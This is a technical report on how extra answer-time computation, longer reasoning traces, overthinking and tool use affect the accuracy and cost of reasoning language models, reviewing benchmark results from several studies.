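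How much voting helps depends on the test. In OpenAI's results for o1, a vote among 64 attempts added 9 points on AIME 2024 but less than 1 point on GPQA Diamond. Wrong answers on AIME can scatter over 1,000 possible numbers, so they rarely outvote the right one. On a four-option science question like those in GPQA Diamond, a model that gets the chemistry wrong probably picks the same wrong option repeatedly.

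In August 2024, before o1 appeared, Snell and colleagues compared these methods using a Google model on the MATH benchmark. Repeatedly revising one answer worked better on easy problems, while harder ones needed a mix of revisions and separate attempts. Matching the method to the difficulty was about four times as efficient as picking the best of many attempts. On problems that a small model could sometimes solve, extra computation could help more than switching to a model 14 times as large, but it helped very little on the hardest problems.

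In January 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues released s1, a 32-billion-parameter model they fine-tuned on only 1,000 reasoning traces from a Google reasoning model. They lengthened s1's own traces with software that blocked it from stopping too early and added the word "Wait". This raised its AIME 2024 score from 50% to 57%, but the gain is only two problems out of 30 and could easily be chance. The more useful finding is that s1 became more accurate with longer traces without any reinforcement learning of its own.

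### What a tenfold increase buys

OpenAI published two charts with o1, one of AIME accuracy against training compute and one against compute at answer time. Both have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each equal step multiplies the computation by the same factor, and the points in both lie close to a straight line. Toby Ord (2025), in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, measured the slopes. A hundredfold increase in compute at answer time took accuracy from about 20% to about 80%. In that range,

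$$\text{accuracy} \approx 20 + 30 \log_{10} C$$

where $C$ is the computation per answer as a multiple of the starting amount. A tenfold increase buys 30 percentage points, and a doubling buys 9. But the price of each point keeps rising. Going from 20% to 50% takes 9 extra units of computation, and going from 50% to 80% takes another 90. The line also has to bend eventually, since a further tenfold increase would put accuracy at 110%.

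Repeated attempts raised accuracy much less. For each tenfold increase in computation, voting among 64 attempts added about 5 points, and using OpenAI's learned scorer to choose among 1,000 attempts added about 6. This is partly because these methods started from 74%, with fewer problems left to solve. OpenAI had also run o1 at its maximum thinking setting, so a longer trace may not have been available.

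### Which tasks benefit

In *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025), Balachandran, Chen and colleagues at Microsoft Research ran nine models five times each on eight kinds of problem, including calendar planning, mazes and route-finding. Reasoning models improved the best score on every task, but by varying amounts, and no model led on all of them. For example, o3-mini beat Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 19 points on AIME 2025 but trailed it by 26 on calendar planning.

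Models that used more tokens did not always score higher. DeepSeek-R1 used at least five times as many tokens as Claude 3.7 Sonnet on AIME 2025, but their scores were within 3 points of each other. On GPQA, the reasoning models used more tokens on chemistry and biology questions but did worse on them. Comparing different models can't isolate the effect of length, though, because the models differ in many other ways.

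Balachandran and colleagues also estimated how much a perfect selector would add, by taking the best of five attempts (pass@5). The table covers four of their tasks. In 3SAT, the model must find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of conditions with three variables each. In SpatialMap, it must work out where objects lie relative to each other.

| Task | GPT-4o, one attempt (%) | GPT-4o, best of five (%) | o1, one attempt (%) | o1, best of five (%) |
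|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3SAT | 13.0 | 35.1 | 88.9 | 98.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 48.1 | 74.2 | 76.7 | 90.4 |
| Maze | 45.1 | 68.3 | 80.0 | 95.0 |
| SpatialMap | 66.4 | 78.2 | 83.8 | 89.1 |

GPT-4o's best of five on GPQA is only 3.5 points below a single attempt by the best reasoning model. The researchers take this as a sign that training a model to verify and select its own answers could almost close the gap. But GPQA questions have four options, so five random guesses would include the right one $1 - 0.75^5 \approx 76\%$ of the time, more often than GPT-4o's five attempts did. On a multiple-choice test, a perfect selector mostly supplies the answer, so the gains on Maze and SpatialMap, which are also multiple choice, have the same problem.

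3SAT gives cleaner evidence because its answers are hard to guess and a simple program can check them, so a user could have a perfect selector in practice. Even with one, GPT-4o solved far fewer problems in five attempts than o1 did in one. In further runs with up to 50 times as many calls, chat models came close to reasoning models on some tasks but gained less on the most complex ones.

### Token budgets in 2026

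Current models often work as agents, which run commands, read the results and continue for hours. In *More compute, more capability* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) varied how many tokens such agents could use. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering by about 25%. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, agents solved about 8% of the problems only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some problems took 50 million. An earlier AISI analysis of cyber tasks found that each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. This is the same logarithmic pattern as in the o1 chart, at far larger budgets.

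On HealthBench, which tests answers to medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual token budget. AISI suggests that more computation helps most where an agent can test its own work, for instance by running code, and helps little where feedback is weak or missing. This explanation only loosely fits the difference between o1's voting results in mathematics and science, since o1 had no outside feedback in either.

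Newer models also gained more from a larger token budget than older ones did. AISI measures this with the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. Raising the budget twentyfold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, raised the estimated horizon on cyber tasks at the current frontier about sevenfold, from about 2 hours to 14. Some of those tokens go to deeper reasoning, but many go to the steps that a long task requires. AISI found that even the successful runs that used the fewest tokens needed more of them on tasks that take people longer.

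A very long run also outgrows the model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. GPT-5.6 Sol's window holds a million tokens, and beyond that the software has to replace earlier work with a summary. Ord guesses that the gains from longer traces will slow at that point, which could make many cooperating agents competitive with one long trace. AISI's success rates kept rising well past a million tokens, but its token counts are totals for a whole run and don't show how long any one trace was.

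### What the gains cost

The most famous result from expensive answer-time computation came on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. In December 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% with six attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024. The ARC Prize Foundation estimated that the six-attempt run cost about $20 per puzzle. At the same price per attempt, the 1,024-attempt run would have cost about $3,400 per puzzle. The foundation later raised its estimates roughly tenfold because it judged a more expensive OpenAI model a better guide to o3's price.

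The extra attempts raised the score by 12 points for about 170 times the computation, or 5 points per tenfold increase. Ord compared versions of OpenAI's reasoning models that used different numbers of tokens on the same test and found a gain of roughly 30 points per tenfold increase. The o3 preview had less room left to improve, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the difference between them is consistent with the AIME results.

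By early 2026, the foundation had verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per puzzle. That cost is about a fortieth of the lower estimate for o3's cheaper run, which scored much lower. By then, developers had had more than a year to train on puzzles of this kind, so costs may have fallen more slowly on less familiar problems.

Attempting unsolved mathematics costs much more. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test of 68 conjectures that Paul Erdős posed or popularised, all still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues Erdős's problems, selected them for difficulty and importance. An agent gets one attempt at each, with $300 of computation and 72 hours, and must write its proof or disproof in Lean, whose checker can pick out correct proofs almost without error.

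GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, at $218 and $247, in a run that cost about $20,000. Four other models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts, with larger budgets and different harnesses. Across all attempts, Astra solved five problems, for a total of more than $220,000.

| Problem number | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
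|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Spending eleven times as much produced two and a half times as many solutions. Astra solved problems 74 and 126 on every attempt, so repeating them added nothing. Every success on the other three solved problems cost more than $300, so the larger budget for each attempt probably mattered more than the number of attempts. Most of the money went to failed attempts, including 172 at the remaining problems that produced no proof, and nobody could have known beforehand which problems Astra could solve.

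A reliable selector also requires extra work. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) warn that a model may find a correct argument but fail to write it in Lean, often because Lean's library lacks a standard result that the argument needs. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture, its ordinary proof was 18 pages long, while the later Lean version took 1.2 million lines.

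By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) results page. Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's October release of 722 manuscripts. Astra's 3% therefore understates what AI could do that autumn. OpenAI used a different model and did not have to follow Epoch's rules, so its solutions don't show that $300 a problem was too little.

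### Returns to training compute

Reinforcement learning also uses computation, but a developer does that training once, whereas a long trace uses more computation for every answer. In the o1 charts, a hundredfold increase in training compute raised AIME accuracy from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points per tenfold increase, which is about half the gain from a tenfold increase in compute at answer time. Ord found a similar gain per tenfold increase in a later chart of o1 and o3, where a 10,000-fold increase in training compute raised accuracy from about 26% to 88%.

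A straight line can't describe the whole of training. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues fitted S-shaped curves to their training runs in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). The formula is

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

where $R_0$ is accuracy before training, $A$ is the ceiling that accuracy approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply it improves. With $B = 1$, a run has made 9% of its total gain at a tenth of $C_{\text{mid}}$, 50% at $C_{\text{mid}}$, 91% at ten times that and 99% at a hundred times. The first two tenfold increases each add 41% of the gain, and the next adds only 8%. Anyone who saw just the middle of such a curve on a logarithmic axis would take it for a straight line.

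The study used more than 400,000 GPU-hours. The researchers could predict accuracy on held-out problems up to 100,000 GPU-hours, about as many as R1-Zero took, from the early part of a run. Some training recipes had higher accuracy ceilings than others, but many popular adjustments, such as how the algorithm averages and normalises its updates, mainly changed how quickly a model approached its ceiling. A recipe that looks better in a short run may therefore have no advantage in a long one. Each ceiling applies to a particular model, recipe and set of problems, so it isn't a general limit on reinforcement learning.

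### Will poor returns slow progress?

Ord concludes from these slopes that reinforcement learning will soon become too expensive to drive much further progress. By his figures, using ten times the training compute improves performance about as much as using three times the tokens at answer time. In OpenAI's charts, o3 matched o1 with about a third of the tokens, and Ord puts o3's reinforcement learning compute at about ten times o1's.

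A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added little to the total cost while it was a small part of training. If it grows from 1% to 10% of the cost of pretraining, the total rises from 1.01 to 1.1 times that cost, or about 9%. If it already costs as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times the cost of pretraining, which is 5.5 times as much. A chart from xAI suggests that reinforcement learning for Grok 4 had matched pretraining by July 2025. Ord expected one or two more cheap jumps at most. He argued that developers would then have to rely on longer traces, which multiply the cost of every answer.

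Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes through longer outputs, but disputes that the added cost lasts. It estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini at high effort needed about 43 million tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 at low effort needed about 5 million that December. After accounting for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also found that prices fell very rapidly at fixed performance, but notes that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks came from using more expensive models.

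Falling prices answer only part of Ord's argument, because they make last year's best performance cheap, while he is concerned with what the next improvement will cost. Epoch's other objection is more relevant to that concern. Epoch considers the evidence on training slopes thin, since it consists of a few points on charts from one company. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best recipe improved more than twice as steeply as GRPO on comparable benchmarks. Doubling the slope in the o1 chart would make training compute about as productive as compute at answer time, but it would not change the calculation behind the 5.5-fold cost increase.

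Developers can't keep increasing training compute tenfold every few months either. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* predicts that reinforcement learning compute will eventually grow only as fast as overall training compute, about fourfold a year. By Ord's rule, a fourfold increase raises scores only as much as doubling the tokens used at answer time, or about 9 points in the middle of the AIME curve.

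The 2026 results contradict the strongest version of Ord's forecast. AISI estimated that, with a fixed limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, the time horizon of leading models on cyber tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Longer runs can't explain progress at a fixed limit. Better pretraining, better training methods or more reinforcement learning could, but AISI's data can't be used to separate their effects. Newer models may also cost more per token. But for models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so a large part of the progress at the frontier depends on using more tokens.

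Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates spending more on the same task from taking on a larger task. Larger tasks would also cost more with human labour, so a larger bill need not mean that models are becoming less economical. On tasks that current models complete half the time, Redwood Research estimates that computation costs roughly 3% as much as human work, and finds that this share has not risen as models improved. If the figure leaves out failed attempts, and each costs about as much as a success, the share doubles to about 6%. Someone also has to identify the successful attempts, and where no program can do that, checking could cost more than the computation.

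In a February 2026 forum discussion, Ord restated his view that every kind of compute scaling needs exponentially growing inputs to produce steady gains, and that this growth can't continue forever. The AISI and ARC-AGI-1 results are compatible with that view, because cheaper computation and better methods can supply the growth for some years, though perhaps not evenly. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage of computing power will raise the price of the most capable models, while everyday users move to smaller models that soon match today's best.

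## When does longer reasoning lower accuracy?

Longer reasoning usually raises accuracy, but after finding the right answer, a model may keep writing, which wastes tokens, or switch to a wrong answer, which lowers accuracy. Researchers call both overthinking, although wasted tokens don't show that accuracy fell. The narrower term, inverse scaling, means that accuracy falls as reasoning gets longer.

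### Tokens written after the answer

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, measured how much three small models wrote after reaching the right answer. They split each correct response to a MATH-500 problem into steps at line breaks, then divided the position of the first step containing the right answer by the total number of steps. In all three models, more than half of the correct responses continued past that step. In one example, the model reached the answer after 500 tokens and wrote another 452.

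This measure relies on hindsight, because a check that confirms a correct answer can be judged wasteful only with the answer key, which the model doesn't have. These models also solve 83% to 94% of MATH-500, so there was usually no error for a check to find.

The researchers argue that the models could stop earlier but that ordinary sampling hides this ability. Their method, SAGE (Self-Aware Guided Efficient Reasoning), samples several possible next steps and keeps the partial traces with the highest average log-probability per token. It accepts a trace as soon as the model ends its thinking. On 100 MATH-500 problems, a token-by-token version of this search raised accuracy from 84% to 92% and cut the average response from 3,419 tokens to 2,609. Those token counts exclude the alternatives that the search discarded, so the search doesn't necessarily save computation.

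The saving comes from training on SAGE's traces, which make up two of the eight attempts in each GRPO group. The model learns to write similar traces in a single pass. The Decoder's *Study shows why reasoning models often think far beyond the solution* reports that the trained models used 44.1% fewer tokens on average and scored 2.1% higher.

SAGE is only part of the reason for this. The training also limited each attempt to about 8,000 tokens, which favours short traces whatever the sampling method. On AIME 2024, ordinary GRPO under the same limit cut the average trace of DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model from 11,305 tokens to 8,424. Adding SAGE cut it to 6,422, so SAGE accounts for about 40% of the total reduction in this case.

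### Tasks with inverse scaling

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which longer reasoning might lower accuracy, and compared different lengths of reasoning in two setups. In the controlled setup, they used phrases such as "think harder" and a token budget to ask Claude and open models for more or less thinking, and changed the effort setting for OpenAI's models. In the natural setup, they mentioned no budget, took five responses to each question, ranked them by length and compared accuracy across the ranks.

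In the simplest task, the model reads that it has two fruits, such as an apple and an orange, along with one to five irrelevant statements, and must say how many fruits it has. The answer is always 2. The distractors are either mathematical, such as statements about probabilities, or snippets of Python code. A separate task uses 200 logic puzzles in which the model must work out from a list of clues who has which property. The table shows how accuracy changed as the reasoning got longer.

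| Task | Setup | Claude Opus 4 | OpenAI o3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, mathematical distractors | Controlled | Near 100% to 85–90% | Stable | No comparable fall |
| Counting, mathematical distractors | Natural | Similar fall | Slight fall | 70% to 30% with five distractors |
| Counting, Python distractors | Controlled | Near 100% to about 80% | Rose | No clear change |
| Counting, Python distractors | Natural | Smaller fall | Rose with one distractor, otherwise noisy | No clear change |
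| Logic puzzles | Controlled | Rose, fell, then recovered | Mostly noisy, rose on the largest puzzles | Fell |
| Logic puzzles | Natural | Fell | Fell | Fell |

o3 resisted these distractors but had a different weakness. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resemble famous paradoxes. One says that in a room of a certain number of people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, and asks how many rooms there are. Adding more distractors made o3 more accurate, apparently because the paradox became harder to recognise and the model stopped applying the famous solution.

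In the regression task, models predicted students' grades from habits such as study time, sleep and stress. Study time had by far the strongest correlation with the real grades, at 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, and its errors grew. Results for other models were mixed, and Qwen3-32B improved. Including 8 or 16 example students with their real grades in the prompt largely fixed the problem. The models then looked for similar students among the examples, so they had less need to guess which habits mattered.

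Gema and colleagues also found that accuracy stayed high with longer reasoning on standard arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant sentences. They designed their own tasks to expose failures, so the results on those tasks are good evidence that inverse scaling happens but little evidence of how often users would encounter it.

### Long traces as a symptom

Models tend to write more on harder questions. Suppose a model answers easy questions correctly 90% of the time in about 1,000 tokens, and hard ones 30% of the time in about 10,000. Its long responses will be right a third as often as its short ones, even if length has no effect on accuracy. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that errors on questions about other people's beliefs cluster among the longest responses, most of all on the hardest benchmark, but difficulty alone could produce that pattern.

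Comparing several responses to the same question removes this source of confusion. Huang and colleagues cite an experiment on AIME 2025 in which longer responses were more likely to be wrong on 72% of the problems that had both right and wrong answers. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) also compares lengths within each question. Length mattered mainly on questions that the model sometimes solved. On those questions, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of a correct response, and it was lower for both shorter and longer responses.

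Even on a single question, though, an attempt may be long because the model made an early mistake and used thousands of tokens trying to recover. That may explain why R1's fall from 70% to 30% appeared only in the natural setup. In the controlled setup, the experimenter chooses the budget, so an early mistake can't explain a difference between budgets. But Gema and colleagues found only a modest correlation between the requested budget and the actual length, and telling a model to "think harder" may change both how it reasons and for how long.

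In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) controlled length more directly by cutting off the trace at a fixed budget and using the "Wait" method from s1 if the model tried to stop sooner. The 32-billion-parameter distilled R1 improved on AIME from 28.2% at 500 tokens to 55.8% at 12,000, then fell to 54.9% at 16,000, a drop of about half a problem out of 60. On GPQA Diamond, accuracy fell from 55.6% at 10,000 tokens to 53.1% at 16,000, or about five questions. The best budget on MATH-500 ranged from 1,000 tokens for the easiest problems to 7,500 for the hardest, which is better evidence that one budget doesn't suit every question.

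Forcing a model to continue reasoning might itself cause mistakes, so Zhou and colleagues also examined traces that were long without forcing. Accuracy in these traces fell from 54.2% at 6,000–8,000 tokens to 47.3% at 12,000–16,000, much as it did in forced traces. They conclude that forcing did not cause the decline, but accuracy in the unforced traces could have fallen because harder problems led to longer traces.

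Zhou and colleagues' data also have flaws. The unforced accuracies average about 55% over 560 problems, 500 of them from MATH-500. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 94.8% for the same model on MATH-500. Zhou and colleagues sampled at temperature 0 and Guan and colleagues at 0.6, which may explain some of the gap.

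Zhou and colleagues also report that beyond about 7,000 tokens, the model changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. The counts behind this claim can't be correct as described. Each should include every change from a given budget up to 16,000 tokens, so the count should shrink as the starting budget rises. But the paper lists 31 right-to-wrong changes from 1,000 tokens onward and 79 from 12,000 onward.

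Guan and colleagues held both the question and the trace fixed. They cut each trace at many places, made the model answer immediately, and sampled 16 answers at each cut. Across six open models and 963 questions, 64.3% of the thinking tokens came after accuracy peaked, and final accuracy was 9.0 percentage points below the peak.

The 9-point loss is probably an overestimate, because the highest of many noisy measurements is usually too high. Suppose a model's true accuracy on a question stays at 50% throughout a trace. With 16 independent answers at each of 30 positions, the highest measured accuracy will be 75% on average, so accuracy will appear to fall 25 percentage points from the peak to the end. The researchers' own check also suggests an overestimate, since the measured loss was 11.1 percentage points with 4 answers per position and was still shrinking as the number rose to 16.

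The comparison of neighbouring points doesn't depend on picking a peak in accuracy. Most later steps left accuracy unchanged, and in some late stretches it fell more often than it rose. This suggests that much of the later reasoning was wasted and that it lowered accuracy to a lesser extent. Reasoning as a whole still doubled the models' average accuracy, from 36% with no thinking to 72% with the complete trace.

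### Why more reasoning can do harm

A simple calculation helps explain why reconsidering an answer might help on hard questions and hurt on easy ones. Suppose each round of reconsideration turns a right answer into a wrong one with probability $a$ and a wrong one into a right one with probability $b$. If accuracy after $n$ rounds is $p_n$, then

$$p_{n+1} = (1-a)\,p_n + b\,(1-p_n)$$

and accuracy approaches $b/(a+b)$. With $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.10$, the limit is 67%. On questions that the model first answers correctly 95% of the time, further rounds lower accuracy, but on questions where it starts at 20% they raise it. Real probabilities differ between questions, but the example fits the finding that easier problems have smaller best budgets.

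Zhou and colleagues read 80 cases in which a right answer became wrong. In 54, the model explicitly reconsidered the answer and rejected it. In one of these, it correctly counted 220 possibilities, then suggested that it might have counted some twice and changed the answer to 198. In another 10 cases, the trace had become repetitive and unfocused.

Distraction seems to work differently. In the counting tasks, models often considered the simple answer and then went back to the irrelevant details. Gema and colleagues suggest that the models try to use all the information in the prompt. This habit probably helps on exam problems, which rarely include irrelevant facts, so training on them may reinforce it.

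Errors can also accumulate, as they may have done in the Tower of Hanoi puzzles. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) suggests this is one reason longer traces were often less accurate on proofs. But many errors never reach the answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), models carried an early error through to the answer in 33.5% of cases, corrected it in 29.3% and bypassed it in the rest. Whether an error affected the answer depended more on the task's difficulty than on the error's position. Among late errors with three or four steps remaining, 38.1% affected the answer on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, compared with 4.8% on school arithmetic. Accumulated errors are therefore a plausible reason for lower accuracy on long proofs, but they are unlikely to explain it on tasks as simple as counting two fruits.

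A model may also abandon a good approach before finishing it, which researchers call underthinking. The studies above offer less evidence of this. In 16 of the 80 cases, the model made a mistake after switching to another valid method, but it had already finished the first one. The longest traces on the logic puzzles are closer to underthinking, since the models kept testing new hypotheses and doubting their earlier deductions. Cutting such a trace short wouldn't necessarily help, because the model might not have finished any approach yet.

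### Length penalties, early stopping and routing

Developers can train a model to write less by reducing the reward for long traces. Huang and colleagues compared several methods, each applied to DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model. LC-R1 and Efficient Reasoning use length penalties, while AdaptThink trains the model to adjust its thinking to the difficulty of the question.

| Further training | MATH-500 (%) | Tokens | AIME 2024 (%) | Tokens |
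|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6 | 3,871 | 51.9 | 11,305 |
| LC-R1 | 87.3 | 2,076 | 51.7 | 6,820 |
| Efficient Reasoning | 89.8 | 2,408 | 51.9 | 6,667 |
| AdaptThink | 88.9 | 2,199 | 52.1 | 6,679 |
| GRPO | 92.0 | 3,219 | 52.5 | 8,424 |
| GRPO with SAGE | 93.0 | 2,141 | 55.3 | 6,422 |

The length penalties lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 points on MATH-500 but hardly at all on AIME, where they removed about 40% of the tokens. SAGE did best in this comparison, which its developers ran, but it doesn't always preserve accuracy. It halved the length of Qwen3-8B's traces on AIME 2025 when used with GSPO, a variant of GRPO, and lowered the score from 67.3% to 66.0%.

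Other methods don't change the model's weights. Routing decides before the model starts whether a question needs reasoning, a fixed budget sets a token limit for each question, and early stopping ends the trace when further work looks unhelpful. Guan and colleagues used their measurements of accuracy along the traces to calculate how well each method could do with perfect choices. To match the accuracy of complete traces, perfect routing needed 71% of the tokens, perfect limits for each question needed 35%, and perfect early stopping needed 14%.

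No real system can choose this well, because these calculations use the measured accuracy at each stopping point. Early stopping also gains the most from chance peaks in accuracy, so the 14% figure is probably too optimistic. The three published methods the researchers tested, one of each kind, all fell short of their theoretical best. Zhou and colleagues report a more modest result for a stopping rule based on hesitant phrases, changes of answer and falling confidence. It kept 97% of peak accuracy with 60% of the computation.

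### Models released in 2026

Most of this evidence comes from models released in 2025 or earlier. In tests of newer commercial models, accuracy levels off more often than it declines. *FutureSim* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on forecasting world events and found that accuracy rose with effort up to the "high" setting, with no further gain at "xhigh". In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 identified the meaning of a word in context with 93.7%, 93.6%, 94.2% and 94.6% accuracy at four rising levels of effort.

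*CLASHarness* (2026), a computer-use benchmark involving conflicts between agents, comes closest to showing a decline. Opus 4.8 passed 21.3% of the tasks at low effort, 23.8% at medium and 22.8% at high. The paper's paired comparisons imply about 600 tasks, so the drop from medium to high is about six tasks. Some of the drop may come from the limit of 20 steps per task, since Opus 4.8 ran out of steps in 2.8% of runs at medium effort and 6.2% at high. Claude Opus 5 scored almost the same at medium and high, while Claude Sonnet 5 gained a clear 7 points from low to high.

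None of these three tests used the distractors or paradoxes that misled Opus 4 and o3, so they don't show whether 2026 models still have those weaknesses. Effort settings also control length only roughly, and a model that has learned to stop early on easy questions may not write much more at a higher setting.

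## What do tools add to trained reasoning?

Without tools, a reasoning model has to do every calculation in text and recall every fact from its weights. Longer traces can't supply a fact the model never learned, and they give a long calculation more chances to go wrong. A search engine or a program can help if the model calls it at the right time and uses the result well. Developers train models to do this with a modified form of RLVR.

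### Training with tool calls

A trace with tools contains text from two sources, and one attempt goes as follows.

1. The model reasons in text until it writes a tool call, such as a short program or a search query, between special markers.
2. The surrounding software pauses the model, runs the program or the search, and inserts the result into the trace. If the program fails, it inserts the error message.
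3. The model continues from there and may make more calls.
4. Once the model gives a final answer, a program checks it and assigns one reward to the whole attempt.

Ordinary RLVR makes every token of a successful attempt more probable. But the model did not choose the words of a search result, so training on them would teach it to predict web pages and might even encourage it to invent results. Researchers therefore exclude the inserted text from the update. If $\ell_t$ is what token $t$ contributes to the training objective, and $I_t$ is 1 for tokens the model wrote and 0 for inserted ones, the objective for one attempt is

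$$J = \frac{\sum_t I_t\,\ell_t}{\sum_t I_t}$$

In a trace with 200 tokens from the model and 800 from search results, the search results would otherwise supply 80% of the terms.

### Code in mathematics

*ReTool* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model, to run Python while solving mathematics problems. The model was first fine-tuned on reasoning traces in which code and its output replaced calculations written out in text, then trained using PPO with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and −1 otherwise. Neither using code nor writing code that ran earned a reward, so the model had to learn when running code was worthwhile from whether its final answers were correct.

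The baseline is the same model, fine-tuned on text-only traces and trained with reinforcement learning without code. The table gives average accuracy over 32 runs.

| Training | Code at test time | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 26.7 | – |
| Fine-tuning on traces with code | Yes | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| Text fine-tuning, then RL without code | No | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Code fine-tuning, then RL with code | Yes | 67.0 | 49.3 |

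The code-trained model needed 400 training steps, while the text-only model trained for 1,080. Access to an interpreter can't explain the whole difference, because the model in the second row also had one and scored 26 points lower on AIME 2024. During reinforcement learning, the average response shrank from about 10,000 tokens to 6,000, while the programs became almost five times as long.

The text-only baseline looks weak, though. DeepSeek's longer run on the pretrained version of this model reached 47.0% on AIME 2024 without tools. Feng and colleagues also applied their method to DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter model, which then scored 72.5%. DeepSeek had reported 72.6% for that model without tools or further training. These figures show no gain from tools for a model that already reasoned well in text, but code may still have helped, because the two groups used different test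 settings.

### Web search

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained models to search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Each query returned three passages, and the model earned a reward only if its final answer matched the reference exactly. The paper tested the models on seven sets of factual questions, four of which require combining facts from several passages. The table gives average scores for 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models.

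| Method | Exact matches (%) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned chat model, no search | 18.1 |
| Same model, given three passages for the question | 30.4 |
| RL on the pretrained model, no search | 27.6 |
| RL with search, training on inserted text too | 34.3 |
| RL with search, excluding inserted text | 43.1 |

The paper's main reported improvement, 41%, is over the second row, an untrained model given retrieved passages. The gain over reinforcement learning without search is 15.5 points, and more than half of that depended on excluding the inserted text. The choice of algorithm mattered almost as much, since the same pretrained model averaged 35.0% when trained with GRPO instead of PPO.

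Search helped most on PopQA, which has many questions about little-known subjects, raising the score from 20.2% to 45.7%. We would expect this if search helped mainly by supplying missing facts. The smaller, 3-billion-parameter pretrained model gained less on average. On Bamboogle, a set of two-step questions, it scored 8.8% after training with search and 22.4% after training without it. To use search well, a model also has to break a question into useful queries, and the smaller model seems to have learned this less well.

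### Do tools make new solutions reachable?

In the dispute over elicitation and capability expansion, tools look like an obvious way to expand what a model can solve. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, offer a proof. They count a solution as reachable if the model writes it with at least some small probability $\varepsilon$. Suppose a solution requires the output of a random function, a string of $m$ bits that nobody can predict but the tool can look up. A model with the tool gets the string in one call, while a model without it has to guess. If $p$ is the probability of the full solution with the tool, the probability without it is

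$$p \times 2^{-m}$$

For $m = 20$, that is about a million times smaller. One can always choose a large enough $m$, and an $\varepsilon$ between the two values, so that only the model with the tool can reach the solution.

Mathematics problems rarely depend on a random function, so the paper's second argument, about token budgets, is more relevant in practice. A program that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens to write. Checking them one by one in text would take at least ten million tokens, ten times what GPT-5.6 Sol's context window holds. One of the paper's examples is to find the pairs of whole numbers up to 100 for which a certain polygon exists. The model reasoned in text to reduce the geometry to an equation, then wrote a short program that tested all 10,000 pairs.

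Both arguments are sound, but they concern access to a tool, not training. An interpreter makes the same additional solutions possible for a base model. Testing whether reinforcement learning expands ability further would require giving the tool to both the base and the trained model and comparing their pass@k.

Lin and Xu instead compared Qwen3-8B without tools, an already fine-tuned reasoning model, with a version they had trained to use Python.

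| Benchmark | Text, pass@1 (%) | Code, pass@1 (%) | Text, pass@256 (%) | Code, pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3 | 78.3 | 90.0 | 96.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 51.8 | 68.4 | 86.7 | 96.7 |
| Omni-MATH, 512 hard problems | 35.9 | 51.3 | 68.4 | 82.0 |

The curves don't cross at any number of attempts up to 256, unlike those Yue and colleagues found for text-only training. Code produced a large net gain in coverage on the Omni-MATH problems. About 79 of them (15.4%) were solved only with code, and about 9 (1.8%) only without it.

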